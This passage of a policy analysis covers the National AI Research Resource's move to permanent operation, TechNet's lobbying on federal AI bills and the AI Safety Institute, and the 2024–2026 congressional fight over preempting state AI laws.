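NSF launched the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, following President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order a year later but let the pilot continue. It was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

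In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both belong to public universities, and the head of the Texas center, Dan Stanzione, served on the NAIRR task force. The operations center will run a single website for users, train them, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources. The award is $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego center's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

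| | NAIRR task force's plan | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | About $60 million a year | About $7 million a year |
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million a year | Not part of the operator's award; agencies and companies contribute |
| Users | 150,000 researchers at full capacity | About 900 research teams and educators served since 2024 |

The last row compares different units, since one team may contain many people, and NSF says the pilot has supported "thousands of innovators and students". Even so, the NAIRR is far smaller than the task force intended. The $35 million covers operations and coordination but not research or infrastructure, so it can't buy computing time, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals. NSF has related programs, including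 a $100 million initiative for regional AI computing hubs, which the center will work with.

The bill would no longer create the NAIRR, but it would still protect it. Without a law, an administration could close the NAIRR in much the same way that NSF canceled many research grants from April 2025 onward, including some on detecting deepfakes. The bill would also guarantee some computing time for safety research.

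Passing the bill now could also force NSF to repeat the competition it has just finished. The text introduced in 2025 requires NSF to choose a nongovernmental operator by competition and has no provision for keeping an existing one. It is also unclear whether centers at two state universities would count as nongovernmental.

### Who gains from a public resource?

The NAIRR's supporters describe it as a counterweight to the large technology companies, but its sharpest critics think it would strengthen them. In comments to the NAIRR task force, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology, argued that the government would have to license the infrastructure from the firms that already dominated AI. They said public money would then help those firms expand, and researchers would depend on their tools. They also noted that executives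 from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had promoted the idea.

They wanted the task force to drop the shared infrastructure and instead recommend spending on scholarships, research into AI's social effects, and public oversight. After the pilot began, Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Marketplace in *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that she was still skeptical of the NAIRR's goals.

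Three Stanford HAI researchers and a co-author answered in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* that power over AI research was already concentrated in a few companies, and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. They proposed that the government buy time on commercial clouds at first while it built its own machines, partly because many universities had found commercial clouds three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. Some consumer advocates also supported the basic idea, including Consumer Reports (2021), which welcomed the NAIRR in the same consultation.

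The critics went too far in arguing that no institution independent of the big platforms could maintain such a resource in the short or medium term. Two university centers with long experience of running supercomputers now operate it. But the Stanford reply depends on the government paying for public machines, and Congress has not funded anything close to the task force's plan. Donations will probably matter more as a result, and the 2025 text encourages them. A university group that tests a company's model on computing time donated by that company has an obvious conflict of interest. The bill requires guidance on scientific integrity and a confidential way to report violations, which would help, but it does not bar donors from attaching conditions.

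TechNet members Amazon and Alphabet could gain sales, because federal research programs already use their cloud services and the bill lists commercial clouds among the resources the NAIRR must offer. At the scale the task force proposed, those sales would be small for companies that large. They may benefit more from reaching students, who often keep using the tools they learn on, and from the recruitment pipeline that the task force suggested partners might gain. OpenAI, another TechNet member, is already a partner in the pilot. Andrew Moore told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that the large AI companies were very interested in supporting the NAIRR, but that none of them thought a single company should supply it.

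TechNet did not mention these interests in either of its letters. The bill also places no new duties on companies that develop or sell AI.

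## The House task force, TechNet's endorsed bills and federal preemption

In February 2024, while the Senate group was still working on its roadmap, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a House task force on AI. Each appointed 12 members, and Jay Obernolte led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quote the task force's own count of 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, though some summaries give 85 recommendations.

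### What the task force recommended

The task force wanted to regulate AI sector by sector, through the agencies that already oversee each industry. A banking regulator would oversee a lending model and a health regulator a diagnostic one, and Congress would legislate in small steps where those agencies fell short. This closely resembles TechNet's October 2023 framework. The day the task force released its findings, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also said they "closely align" with its own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach.

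Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that this approach is "ex-post", meaning that regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. She wanted safety requirements early in development. Her objection is strongest for general-purpose models, because no sector regulator has to check them before release.

The task force credited federal funding of basic science with making modern AI possible and recommended that Congress continue it. The NAIRR's supporters on the task force included Eshoo, Obernolte and Beyer, the past and future House sponsors of the CREATE AI Act.

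The task force did not take a side on state laws. It said Congress could use preemption to set either a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't, and it recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought the discussion highlighted the benefits of a single national framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the task force "completely punts" on the issue. Thierer seems right, since a study would not displace any state law.

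No TechNet statement on the finished report has been found. The closest is a letter of 31 October 2024 to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, in which TechNet (2024) thanked the task force and the Senate working group for gathering views on AI. TechNet also listed what it wanted from the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

### Seven endorsed bills

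TechNet had already chosen most of its bills by then. On 19 September it endorsed seven, which TechNet described as follows:

| Bill | What it would do | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Establish the NAIRR in law | Eshoo, Heinrich |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Award prizes for AI research on problems such as health and energy | Lieu, Booker |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act | Have the Commerce Department inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | Young, Schatz |
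| Technology Workforce Framework Act | Have NIST identify the skills that AI jobs require | Peters, Tillis |
| EPIC Act (unrelated to the privacy group) | Create a nonprofit foundation to bring private money to NIST | Stevens, Coons |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make platforms remove intimate images published without consent, real or AI-generated | Salazar, Cruz |
| NSF AI Education Act | Expand scholarships and training in AI | Fong, Cantwell |

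All seven bills lapsed in January 2025. Sponsors reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and President Trump signed it that May. It appears to be the only one of the seven to become law.

It is also the only one that puts duties on companies, including TechNet members such as Meta and Snap. TechNet was evidently willing to accept a binding rule when the harm was specific and the duty was narrow. But TechNet's endorsement probably made little difference to the outcome, because the bill had sponsors in both parties and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The other six bills would mostly create programs, which members of Congress can easily support but also postpone.

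### A safety institute that measures

The October letter added two bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The Biden administration had created the institute without an act of Congress, and TechNet wanted Congress to make it permanent before the end of the year, with its work "focused on advancing measurement science for assessing AI models".

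Measurement science here means finding out how to test a model so that people can rely on the result. Suppose two laboratories test whether the same chatbot will help someone make a toxin. It refuses nine times out of ten in the first laboratory but only half the time in the second, perhaps because the testers worded their questions differently or made more attempts. A regulator can't do much with either number until someone works out which test better predicts what a determined user would get from the chatbot.

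Much of TechNet's case for a permanent American institute was that it would be better placed to promote American standards abroad, where Britain had its own safety institute and the European Union had enacted its AI Act. TechNet could have made a stronger domestic case, because a measurement institute could develop the audit standards that TechNet later complained were missing. But an institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and TechNet did not ask Congress to require access. Neither bill passed before the Congress ended.

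### From "patchwork" to moratorium

TechNet's language on state laws became stronger. In October 2023 it wanted a federal approach that would avoid a "patchwork". A year later, in the letter to congressional leaders, it wrote that a federal AI strategy "must include full federal preemption". Its main evidence was the number of state AI bills it was tracking, which had risen from 69 in 2023 to 473 by the end of October 2024.

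In March 2025, while the Trump administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, TechNet (2025) suggested a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". This was narrower than full preemption because it did not cover state laws on how companies use AI, and TechNet wrote that states should have room to address high-risk consumer uses where no existing rule applied. But the timing was more favorable to industry than in TechNet's 2024 proposal, which had presented preemption as part of a federal strategy. The moratorium would begin before any federal standards existed and last until the government adopted them, however long that took.

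The same comment proposed that companies and the government share information about national security threats through a voluntary partnership, in exchange for federal guardrails that would preempt restrictive state rules. The terms were uneven because states would lose authority by law, while companies could choose not to take part.

TechNet named neither the CREATE AI Act nor the AI Safety Institute in the March comment, though little more than four months earlier it had called the act "crucial" and the institute "critical". The bill's absence probably means little, because TechNet was writing to the executive branch this time and still asked for money for "national research infrastructure", which fairly describes the NAIRR. It mentioned the NAIRR by name only to praise its teaching materials.

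The institute is harder to explain that way, because it was an office of the executive branch. Its future had been uncertain since Trump revoked Biden's executive order. TechNet still asked the administration to advance measurement science and to favor contractors that already had agreements on third-party testing for national security risks. This probably referred to the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the institute in 2024. So TechNet seems to have kept the request and dropped a name that had become awkward. The administration did something similar when it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

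### The moratorium in the Senate

Congress soon considered a much broader moratorium than TechNet had proposed. Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the Senate version, which tied the ban to federal broadband money.

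Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, planned an amendment to remove the provision. On 30 June Axios (2025) reported that she and Cruz had agreed on a weaker version. It would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.

TechNet applauded the agreement in an undated statement. The statement must come from about 30 June, because Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours, as Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Moore called the deal "a pause on state AI model development legislation". That describes TechNet's March request well, but the deal would also have restricted state laws that burden the use of AI. For example, it could have blocked a state law requiring the hypothetical retailer to tell job applicants about the model that ranks them,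 a law that TechNet's March proposal would have left alone.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. He insisted that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side hadn't backed out, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), though nobody can test that now. But the opposition did cross party lines. Four Republican senators opposed the provision early on, and a group of Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it.

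In September Cruz released a new AI framework and a bill that would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. TechNet thanked him for his leadership. Moore wrote about standards, the workforce and infrastructure, but did not mention state laws. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

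### Executive orders and new bills

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, answered that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

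The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, combined several of TechNet's requests. It would put CAISI, as well as the NAIRR, into law and have CAISI evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines, according to MeriTalk. It would also preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that this would include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but not laws on the use of AI.

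In return, large developers would have to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

TechNet was polite about the draft but did not endorse it. Moore said it should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules and again warned of a patchwork. The draft's mandatory audits may explain her caution.

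The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has narrower preemption. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026).

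On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would turn this preemption into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been working on a separate bill, which would give AI companies a duty of care, allow Washington to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

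By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. The table compares the main proposals, using the state law on notice to job applicants as a test case.

| Proposal | State laws it would stop | Federal rules in their place | Notice to job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, October 2024 | All AI laws, if "full" means full | A federal strategy, mostly undefined | Probably blocked |
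| TechNet, March 2025 | Laws on developing frontier models, until national standards exist | None at first | Allowed |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Many laws that burden AI, for five years | None | At risk |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Allowed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Rules in the same areas | Allowed |
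| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws in those areas that protect people less than the federal law | Rules in the same areas | Allowed |

### Is a patchwork worse than a gap?

TechNet's bill counts are weak evidence of a burden, because most bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them, or about 12 percent. Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot, and TechNet is right that states define AI differently and require different disclosures.

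The industry lacks a good estimate of the cost. TechNet gave none in its October letter or its March comment. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

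The patchwork argument is most convincing for model development. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide, and can't easily train separate versions for California and Texas. If two states required incompatible tests, the developer might have to withdraw from one of them, and a single strict state could in effect set the rules for all fifty. The argument is weaker for a national retailer that uses a hiring model. The retailer already follows the employment law of every state where it has stores, and telling applicants about the model in some of those states would add fairly little work.

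TechNet also argued that a patchwork hurts small businesses most because they have fewer lawyers. That is plausible for rules on everyday uses of AI, but it is a poor argument against rules for frontier models, since legislators can exempt small developers. The June draft's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Opponents of preemption reply that blocking state laws leaves nothing in their place until Congress acts, which it may not do. Blackburn made this case on the Senate floor after abandoning the deal. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, and listed bills on online privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass while states passed their own.

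Events since then support her. If the five-year moratorium had become law in July 2025, it would have been in force for about 17 months by now, and Congress still has no general law on frontier AI to replace what the states would have lost. In that time, California, New York and Illinois adopted safety laws for frontier models. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" those laws, so the states had already tried out part of what Congress is now considering. The moratorium would have discouraged them from passing those laws, at least if they wanted the broadband money.

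Supporters of a moratorium could answer that it would have given Congress time and a deadline. TechNet made the point about time when it said the pause would give Congress "the chance to advance a national AI framework". But a moratorium would also have weakened the industry's reasons to accept such a framework. Relief from state laws is probably the most valuable thing Congress can offer developers in exchange for audits and incident reports, and the 2025 deal would have granted it without requiring anything in return.

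The 2026 bills avoid this problem by pairing preemption with federal duties, and the debate is now over whether states may go further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

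Trahan's floor would address much of Carson's objection, but it would also preserve much of the patchwork of state laws. States could keep adding stricter requirements, and courts would probably have to decide whether each one was "more protective" than the federal rule. Developers could have to comply with a new federal law as well as the state laws that TechNet has been trying to get rid of.
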